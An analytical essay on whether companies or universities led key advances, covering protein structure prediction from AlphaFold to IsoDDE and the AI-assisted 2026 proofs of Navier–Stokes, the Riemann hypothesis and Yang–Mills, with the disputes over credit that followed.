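Events after the contest also suggest that compute mattered more for finding the design than for using it. Baker's group explored designs based on ideas that DeepMind had presented, and by July 2021 it had published *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, which describes a network with accuracy approaching AlphaFold 2's. An academic laboratory does not acquire Google's resources in eight months, so the group's main disadvantage had been not knowing what would work.

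The case that organisation explains DeepMind's win is strongest for 2018, when Xu and Zhang each had part of a good solution but worked largely in secret. In 2020, different groups again had different parts of a solution. AlQuraishi's group and another academic team had built systems that predicted structure directly from sequence, but these used little evolutionary information and performed badly. The leading groups used plenty of it but still predicted distances first and then worked out the structure from them. DeepMind built a single system that used plenty of evolutionary information and predicted structure directly.

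Secrecy among academics is a weaker explanation for 2020, though. DeepMind had explained its 2018 method in enough detail for others to copy, and many did. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, for example, describes plans after the 2018 contest to move to finer distance predictions and more advanced gradient descent. By 2020 both the Baker and Zhang groups were using many of the first AlphaFold's ideas. They still fell much further behind than before, because AlphaFold 2 had important parts that no academic group had built and so none could have shared. AlQuraishi considered the particular people on the team more important than money or organisation, and said that different people at DeepMind would probably have had a different result. If he is right, the case is weaker evidence about companies in general.

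DeepMind also entered the field at a good time. The best contact predictions had more than doubled in accuracy by 2016, and Xu had just shown that deep learning worked on the problem. From then on, much of the remaining difficulty was in machine learning, DeepMind's strength. But its choice of problem can't explain why it beat the academic groups, since they had chosen the same problem and were tested on the same proteins. Its timing is still a reason to doubt that DeepMind would do as well on a problem where less groundwork had been done.

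### How much sooner did the result come?

The first AlphaFold probably put the field ahead by two years at most. Xu was already predicting distances between amino acids, and AlQuraishi thought that without DeepMind the field might have reached a similar level by the 2020 contest.

It is harder to judge how far ahead AlphaFold 2 was. AlQuraishi says that in 2018 he did not expect scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, which would put DeepMind seven or more years ahead. He did not publish that part of his forecast at the time. He did predict that groups would get the overall fold right by about 2022, and the runner-up in 2020 was roughly on that schedule or a little ahead. The runner-up had also learned from the first AlphaFold, so academic progress might have been slower without DeepMind.

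On the other hand, AlQuraishi concluded that the problem was easier than he and others had expected. If so, his forecast was too pessimistic about everyone, and an academic group might have found a similar design well before the late 2020s. Baker's quick success doesn't settle this, because his group already knew a solution existed and roughly what it looked like. A lead of two to seven years seems plausible.

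## Did the lead in protein science last?

DeepMind's lead in predicting the structures of single proteins shrank to very little in under a year. The company presented AlphaFold 2's results at the CASP14 prediction contest at the end of November 2020. On 15 July 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, a network whose accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's. DeepMind did not publish its full method and code until the same day, so Baker's group had worked from the outline DeepMind gave at the contest.

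RoseTTAFold's design differed from AlphaFold 2's. The review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes a network that processes the aligned sequences, a map of the distances between amino acids, and the protein's 3D coordinates together, so that each can influence the other two throughout. AlphaFold 2's main module works only on sequences and pairs of amino acids, and a second module handles the coordinates.

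The RoseTTAFold paper has 32 authors from several universities, almost as many as the 34 on the AlphaFold 2 paper. An author list doesn't show how many people built the network, but academics could clearly organise a large project once they knew roughly what to build.

OpenFold is a better test of whether compute had been the barrier. DeepMind had released the code for running AlphaFold 2 but not for training it. To build OpenFold, AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University and its partners wrote their own training code, trained the network from scratch, and by 2022 had matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. So universities could afford to train a network like AlphaFold 2 once somebody had published the design, as the Oxford blog post's cost estimate suggested. But OpenFold's developers didn't have to pay for the failed experiments that came before the design.

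DeepMind did not enter the next contest, in 2022, but Yang Zhang said in Nature's *After AlphaFold* that "everyone is using AlphaFold." Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, found that no group stood out and that most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. The highest scorer, PEZYFoldings, came from a Japanese chip company, and university groups were close behind.

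### AlphaFold 3 and its open successors

In May 2024, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021, published AlphaFold 3. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. It replaces AlphaFold 2's structure module with diffusion, a technique also used in image generators. During training, a program moves the atoms of known structures by random amounts, and the network learns to put them back. To make a prediction, the network starts with atoms in random positions and moves them into a structure in many small steps. Different starting positions can produce different structures, so users can generate many and pick one.

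Baker's group released RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a program for the same range of molecules, a few months before DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, according to *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*. AlphaFold 3 was considerably more accurate in DeepMind's own tests.

The journal Nature published AlphaFold 3 without its code. Researchers could use it only through a DeepMind website, which limited the number of jobs per day and the choice of small molecules. Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter objecting that nobody could properly check or build on a program they couldn't run themselves. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and released it in November 2024. As Scientific American reports, the release covered the code for running the model, but the trained weights (the model's adjustable numbers) were for academic research,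 so drug companies still couldn't use them.

Other developers had already begun to fill the gap. In September 2024 the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 and reported that it placed small molecules correctly in 77% of cases on a standard test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. A group at MIT released Boltz-1 in November, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Protenix. The OpenFold developers released OpenFold3 in October 2025 (Voss, 2026, *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*).

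By Chai's figures, DeepMind's lead on that test lasted about four months. But companies made two of these four models, so academics deserve only part of the credit for the fast copying.

### The contests of 2024 and 2026

The 2024 contest gave the first blind comparison of AlphaFold 3 with its rivals. Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University ran the contest's proteins through DeepMind's public server and submitted the results. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 had an average GDT_TS of 87.1 on single proteins, against about 85.5 for AlphaFold 2. The difference came from a few targets.

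For complexes, meaning several molecules bound together, Elofsson used DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predicted contact surfaces match the real ones. AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.53 and a standard version of AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.46. But this gap closed when a group called MassiveFold ran AlphaFold 2 many more times, typically generating about 8,000 candidate structures per target. Outsiders could therefore make up for an older model by using more compute to run it. He did not test whether AlphaFold 3 would have improved as much with the same treatment.

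Jianyi Yang's academic group in China made the best single-protein predictions, taking the top three places in the ranking in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The group used AlphaFold 3 too, and put a lot of effort into finding more related sequences for the alignments.

Its lead over the plain AlphaFold 3 server was small, and there may not have been room for a larger one. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the contest organisers, found almost no improvement on single proteins since 2022. The organisers think most predictions are now about as close to the measured structures as errors in the measurements allow. If they are right, the scores can't be used to tell which method is best.

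Academic groups had caught up largely by using DeepMind's work. Yuan and colleagues found that groups using either version of AlphaFold did better than groups using neither. During the contest, AlphaFold 3 was available only through a website that allowed 20 jobs a day per account, though entrants could get more predictions by registering more accounts. The university group with the best score in the world was therefore still working within limits set by a company.

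Academic methods remained more competitive where AlphaFold was weak. For RNA, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that deep learning was still no better than traditional methods, and that both usually failed when there was no similar known structure to copy. They think the main reason is that the Protein Data Bank has far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. On single RNA strands, the Vfold group, which combined a traditional method with deep learning, averaged 0.51 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.46 for AlphaFold 3.

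Antibodies were also difficult. An antibody is an immune protein that binds to a foreign molecule, and the two usually have no shared evolutionary history for a program to learn from. The kozakovvajda group got the best results by using a physics-based program to propose ways the molecules might fit together and several versions of AlphaFold to refine them. It still scored poorly on three of the eight targets.

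For the 2026 contest, CASP's organisers looked for problems like these. In their request for proteins, they gave experimenters the rule of thumb that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can predict its structure well. The results were due just before a conference that opened on 30 November, according to CASP (2026).

A Chinese academic team came first in several categories of an international protein structure prediction contest, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The team, from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin, led on single proteins, immune complexes and complexes overall. Its system searches for extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best result.

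The report relies on the supercomputing centre's own account and doesn't name the other entrants, so it doesn't establish whether the team beat any leading company. The team also had a supercomputer that could do about a billion billion calculations per second, which few university groups could use. This fits the view that computing power matters, and that governments, not only companies, can supply it.

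### What Isomorphic has kept private

Alphabet may already have a new lead that these contests don't measure. In February 2026 its subsidiary Isomorphic Labs announced a drug design system called IsoDDE. The company published a technical report of results, which it said showed only part of what the system can do, but kept the system in-house.

IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of an outside benchmark for small molecules. On 334 difficult antibody complexes, it produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions (DockQ score above 0.8) as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, the successor to MIT's open model.

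These figures also imply that AlphaFold 3 produced between eight and nine times as many high-quality antibody predictions as Boltz-2. If that's right, the open models had caught up on easier tests but were still well behind on a problem that is very important for drug development. But Isomorphic was testing its own product against competitors, without CASP's blind conditions. Ratios can also exaggerate how well a program works. A program that succeeds on 20% of targets does 20 times as well as one that succeeds on 1%, but it still fails on four targets in five.

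DeepMind and its sister company have become less open with each system. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code with its paper, but released AlphaFold 3's code six months after the paper and with restrictions. Outsiders have received no code for IsoDDE. The obvious reason is money, since predicting how drugs bind is worth more to a drug company than predicting the shape of a single protein. Three systems are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the first lead was short in large part because DeepMind chose to publish. If it had kept AlphaFold 2 secret, its lead might have lasted the two to seven years that academics would plausibly have needed to match it on their own.

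### Protein design and the Nobel Prize

Protein design is the reverse of prediction. The designer starts with a shape or a task and looks for a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape or perform that task. Baker's group was ahead in design long before AlphaFold existed. In 2003 it made Top7, a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature.

Its best-known recent tool is RFdiffusion, which it first described in late 2022. The group retrained the RoseTTAFold network to remove noise from scrambled structures, the same basic technique that AlphaFold 3 later used. A user can specify a target, such as a site on a virus, and the network turns random positions into a protein backbone that should fit it. A second program, ProteinMPNN, chooses a sequence that should fold into that backbone. Designers then usually run the sequence through a prediction program such as AlphaFold 2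 and discard it if the predicted shape is wrong. DeepMind's work, which relied on training data from academics, thus gave the academic method an effective filter that needs little computing.

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry reflected this division. Half went to Baker for computational protein design, and Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the other half for AlphaFold 2. The split is a poor measure of who contributed what, because the rules allow at most three winners. The prize left out Jinbo Xu, whose distance predictions DeepMind had matched independently in 2018, and the AlphaFold 2 paper's 32 other authors.

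AI companies have since moved into protein design, at first by using other people's tools. In 2026, Anthropic had its language model Claude design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Claude succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, according to Horsman's *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026). About 22% to 35% of the designs worked.

Horsman argues that Claude's contribution was to coordinate specialist programs that protein designers already use every day, including RFdiffusion3 and ProteinMPNN. The instructions ran to about 30,000 tokens and explained which tools to use and when, and how to filter the results.

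*How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Anthropic allowed Claude up to $10,000 of computing per target, which the company admits is more than most protein designers could spend. Anthropic then helped to maintain tools that others had built by having Claude rewrite more than 30 open-source biology models to run about four times as fast on average, and it released the code.

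General-purpose AI models may be starting to work on proteins without specialist tools. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the models could design proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding for five targets. The same month, *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested how well models could predict the next amino acid from the start of a little-studied protein. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein language model tested.

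Neither result shows that a general model can replace AlphaFold. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked AI coding agents to predict structures. They did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but much worse when they couldn't. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models mostly remember structures from their training. If so, they too depend on the public archive, and they will be least useful for unusual proteins, where biologists most need help.

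### Who looks after the field now

According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors over the previous year, and that nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left the company. Jumper had announced in June that he was going to Anthropic, and his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel were to join him there. Those who stayed at DeepMind went to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics and Google's Gemini language model.

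Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, told the newspaper that the strategy for nine years had been to give every project a concrete goal, and that this strategy "has evolved". ifanr's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) says he later responded to the newspaper's report, saying that the science teams had not changed direction but had widened their work, which still included proteins. Both descriptions can be accurate, since DeepMind can be doing more science in total while no longer having a team whose main job is to improve AlphaFold.

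The departures were also part of a wider loss of staff. DeepMind used to hire about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but now hires about two, according to figures from the data firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers suggest that stricter rules on publishing may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists, though rivals' offers could equally explain the change.

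Academics interviewed by Scientific American didn't seem worried. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group helped develop the co-evolution methods that AlphaFold built on, said she would have done the same, since the job was finished. John Moult doubted that the breakup would do much harm "because other people are now doing it, too". DeepMind has kept its database and prediction server online. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that the open-source tool ESMFold2 has also produced a collection of predicted structures that goes well beyond AlphaFold's.

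Their calm is reasonable for the software, which many groups can now run and improve, but new measurements are harder to replace. For the 2024 contest, 56 experimental groups in 15 countries supplied 101 targets, and a US government institute funded the organisers. The drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied data on 228 complexes, each consisting of one of four proteins bound to a small molecule. These were the first such data CASP had received from the industry. Kryshtafovych and colleagues expect more data of this kind to be one of the main sources of future progress. Moult's list of unsolved problems includes proteins that switch between several shapes. Companies and universities still have few measurements of these proteins with which to train a model.

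## Who solved the famous mathematical problems of 2026?

Mathematicians don't need measurements, and those at companies and universities can read the same published work. A proof is right or wrong whoever writes it. So if companies lead in mathematics, the lead must come from their people, their AI models or their computers.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points in a plane. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls this the first time a language model had resolved even a somewhat famous problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The table lists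 the largest results of the autumn. "Unreleased" means the public could not use the model.

| Date (2026) | Result | Who directed the work | Model | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Euler equations can break down under a smooth force | Tristan Buckmaster (New York University) and Alpöge | Claude and OpenAI's Codex, both products on public sale | Lean |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations can break down under a smooth force | OpenAI staff | Unreleased OpenAI model | Lean |
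| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI staff | Unreleased OpenAI model | Lean, with outside experts reviewing |
| 26 October | Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI staff | Unreleased OpenAI model | Lean and a committee of five outside experts |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Heavy use of AI models | Lean |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Unreleased Anthropic model | Lean and several independent checkers |
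| 24 November | Minimum number of steps for a Fourier transform | OpenAI staff | OpenAI model | Lean |
| 24 November | Strongly polynomial linear programming | OpenAI staff | OpenAI model | Lean, for a related result released with it |

The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and since 1965 the usual method has taken about n log n steps for n data points. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026), OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) steps are enough, and that no method can do better in the standard model of such calculations. For a million data points, the new method would take roughly 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million, ignoring constant factors that could favour the old method.

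Linear programming means finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest diet that meets every nutritional need. A strongly polynomial method is an efficient one whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls finding such a method for linear programming one of the two big open problems in optimization.

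### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid of constant density that nobody can compress, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law. Its left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and its right side is the forces acting on that parcel. The second equation means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out.

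The prize question is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. A simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, then y = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and becomes infinite at t = 1. The term (u·∇)u also involves the velocity multiplied by itself, so it could have a similar effect. Viscosity counteracts this by smoothing out differences in speed, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether it always prevented a singularity.

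Infinite speed doesn't require infinite energy. Suppose the fast region halves in length, width and depth while its speed doubles. Its volume falls to an eighth and its energy per unit of volume rises fourfold, so its total energy halves, and the process can repeat forever.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space (A) or in a box that repeats in every direction (B). Statements C and D say that in the same two settings, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown.

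Because the equation includes a force f, mathematicians can write down any flow they like, including one that breaks down, and define f as whatever makes the two sides equal. Usually that force would become infinite too, which is against the rules. The hard part is finding a flow whose enormous terms cancel so exactly that the remaining force stays smooth.

### A year of work and a rumour

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing this approach. Tao (2026) describes their method as repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying waves to an existing flow. The larger flow amplifies each wave exponentially, so that the wave dominates by the time the next one is added. But the force they needed was too rough to satisfy the Clay rules.

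Buckmaster took up their approach with Alpöge in 2025. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that the two worked for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved that the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity) can break down under a smooth force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that Lean confirmed the proof, but that the AI models' English version was barely readable. The pair began rewriting it so that other mathematicians could follow the proof.

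On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems. The company had been training a new model since 28 August, and it decided to try the model on every open Millennium problem and a few other important problems.

### OpenAI's 88 hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff divided agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The staff gave the groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down.

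The staff also set some easier problems, including the Euler equations with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, which surprised the company. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents from the others to it and showed them the Euler solution. They replaced the model with a further-trained version when one became available. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to other groups.

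On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents working at once found a proof of statement C, which also proved statement D. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, and its core shrinks as it speeds up. The agents had sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, enough text to take one person about a thousand years to read without stopping. GPT-6 Astra, which was already on public sale, spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026).

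Scientific American, relying on Buckmaster, first reported that OpenAI had completed the work with a single prompt. OpenAI's own account describes much more human direction, with staff choosing the versions of the problem, deciding where to concentrate the agents and circulating the best ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. But these were mostly decisions a research manager would make, and the agents seem to have produced the mathematics.

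*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. The Lean check still establishes that the equations can break down, but not that the written argument is correct.

### The dispute over credit and data

Both sides agree that a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge started OpenAI's effort, but they disagree about what else OpenAI knew. Buckmaster suspects that the company concentrated on outside forces because it had heard about the pair's method. Most experts left such forces out of the problem, so OpenAI's sudden interest in them looked suspicious to him.

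OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that it had assigned agents to all four statements. It also points out that its Euler result, unlike theirs, uses no force. After reading the pair's work, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the approaches appeared different.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. A team trying to win the prize would naturally read the official rules, and two of the four statements explicitly allow a force. Statement A has since turned out to be false, so no agent could have proved it. A capable system could have arrived at statement C without a tip.

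Whether OpenAI benefited from Buckmaster and Alpöge's data is harder to settle. The two had put all their drafts into Codex. OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but says it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they have no good way to check.

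The rumour could have helped even if it included no mathematics. Knowing that someone has solved a problem makes it much safer to spend money on it, and Willison suggests that such rumours might now lead rivals to spend millions of dollars. The same kind of knowledge helped David Baker's academic group after AlphaFold 2.

The accounts of the negotiations also differ. OpenAI says it contacted the pair on 6 September, believing they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered to publish at the same time and recognise their priority. Buckmaster says the company proposed that he write up its Navier–Stokes result as sole author. He alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, wanted Alpöge excluded for working for a competitor. Scientific American reports that OpenAI has denied all the allegations.

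Buckmaster refused the offer and posted the Euler result two minutes before midnight on 7 September. OpenAI announced its own result the next morning and acknowledged that the pair had been first on the Euler equations with a force. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians were now using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. This practice favours whoever can produce a Lean proof fastest, even if nobody can yet explain the argument.

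### The version without a force

OpenAI had answered the Clay question as written, but many experts had in mind a fluid with no external force acting on it. Scientific American noted in September that it was unclear whether anyone could extend the result to that case.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge did so. They also published a proof for the Euler equations without a force, written with Matei Coiculescu. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) explains how the Navier–Stokes proof works. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales. The mathematicians then prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Lean has checked both results. Tao considers the Euler proof readable and the overall strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof clear, but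 thinks the Navier–Stokes paper still needs work.

Another academic team, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, had been looking for a breakdown without a force. In early September, they used a neural network to find a promising candidate for the Euler equations. According to Tao (2026), they used language models only for secondary tasks such as reviewing earlier papers. They had no rigorous proof, and Tao warned that finding one might take an enormous effort. Buckmaster, Alpöge and Coiculescu published their own proof within eleven weeks, with heavy help from AI.

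OpenAI was first to solve the official Navier–Stokes problem, but a professor and an Anthropic employee solved the version that most experts cared about, so it is wrong to say simply that a company solved Navier–Stokes. The pair would be a mixed team under the rules used to classify papers in the earlier counts.

Readability is especially important here because the answer has little practical use. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well these equations work, as Tao (2026) noted a few days before OpenAI's announcement. The main benefit would be new ideas, and he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of them. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were saying they had learned little from OpenAI's proof, according to Brumfiel's (2026) *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*.

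### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It starts with the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are easy to explain. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

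The positions of these zeros determine how large the error can be in a simple formula for estimating the number of primes. There are roughly 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. Alpöge's proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, whose zeros determine how large the error can be when estimating the number of primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

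His argument derives from a method that Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem, in which curves over finite number systems replace the whole numbers. Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If each point is a zero repeated at least m times, there can be at most D/m points, so a larger m gives a tighter limit for the same degree.

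According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of using a chain of theta lifts to imitate a repeated zero, which has no obvious equivalent in the whole numbers. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Claude proposed using about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

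### Who proved it, and who can explain it?

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement by Alpöge that describes joint work. Alpöge had Claude try to combine two ideas from a much simpler setting, and he identified where to look for something similar in the full problem. From then on, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The model supplied much of the argument, including steps he had not expected.

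The project also drew on a competitor's work. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov's method and ends on 16 November with the finished proof. Anthropic's researchers were already studying the zeta function before the announcement. In August, Claude (2026), a paper that lists the AI model as its author, showed that at least two thirds of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis. The programmer Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Alpöge and another mathematician studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it.

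The November proof came from a project by one mathematician, Alpöge, but it counts as a company result because Anthropic employed him and he used a model unavailable to outsiders. According to Torres, he also discussed the timing of the announcement with the company's leaders. It was announced one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though Maier reports that Alpöge rejects the cynical interpretation of the timing.

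Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, without an ordinary paper. An English draft had run to more than 250,000 pages. He said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, let people trust the proof without reading it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and other volunteers compiled the files and ran them through checkers written by different people. They also confirmed that the final theorem used the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, rather than a new one that might have changed the problem. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

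Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, documents a separate check run on computers at the University of Waterloo. The check showed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel then accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems rely.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also released a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The short edition passed all six kernels that Rubinstein's team tried.

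No complete explanation written for people exists yet. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, but it relies on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't fully prove. The Lean files fill those gaps in code that a computer can check. Number theorists will have to turn that code into ideas they can use elsewhere, and universities will probably do much of that work.

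### The earlier work behind the Yang–Mills proof

In 1954, Yang and Mills wrote down the type of theory that physicists now use to describe the strong nuclear force and other forces. Physicists calculate very successfully with the quantum version, but nobody had proved that those calculations describe a mathematically consistent theory in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The Millennium problem asks for that proof and a proof that the theory's lightest particle has mass. OpenAI proved the first part for a theory that includes only the particles that carry the force.

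OpenAI gave its material to outside experts before publishing it. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the company set up separate groups for its results in mathematics, computer science and physics. Their jobs included checking and explaining the proofs, identifying the earlier work used in them and deciding how to release them. David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired the Yang–Mills group, which included Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the prize problem.

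*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the group's statement of 25 November, reports two shortcomings in OpenAI's work. The theorem OpenAI first offered as its test was slightly too weak to show that the theory the company had built was Yang–Mills theory. The group wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's proof passed. The group also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited".

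As with OpenAI's August results, the missing credit makes the company seem to have gotten further on its own than it did, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint about the 372 results OpenAI released in October. She says the papers lack proper attribution and contain errors serious enough for retraction. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps are new and which are well known. Buckmaster was much more careful about this in September, when he credited the basic idea behind the Euler proof to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

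### What could a professor do that year?

For comparison, Hong Wang of New York University and Joshua Zahl of the University of British Columbia proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions without AI, in a 127-page paper in February 2025. The conjecture is about sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Such a set can have no volume, but according to the conjecture, in three-dimensional space it must still be three-dimensional in a precise technical sense. Wang and Zahl had published important partial results in 2022 and 2024.

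Twenty months later, OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The academics had already settled the three-dimensional case with a proof that specialists could read. OpenAI's result covered far more, but its model could learn from the published work of Wang, Zahl and others.

Working without AI became riskier in 2026. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft within hours of Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

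Buckmaster's work on the Euler equations is the best evidence of what a professor could do with public models. He says he paid for his group's AI tools from his own research funds, and that neither his employer nor Alpöge's was involved. Scientific American judged the result important enough to deserve any award in mathematics. But it took him most of a year, and he relied on years of earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and on a collaborator who knew AI models unusually well.

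By late 2026, a professor could use AI to check a famous proof much more easily than to find one. Public models did much worse without an expert to guide them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved only 3% of Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős problems. But the same model translated OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours, and university mathematicians used public tools to check and study the Riemann proof.

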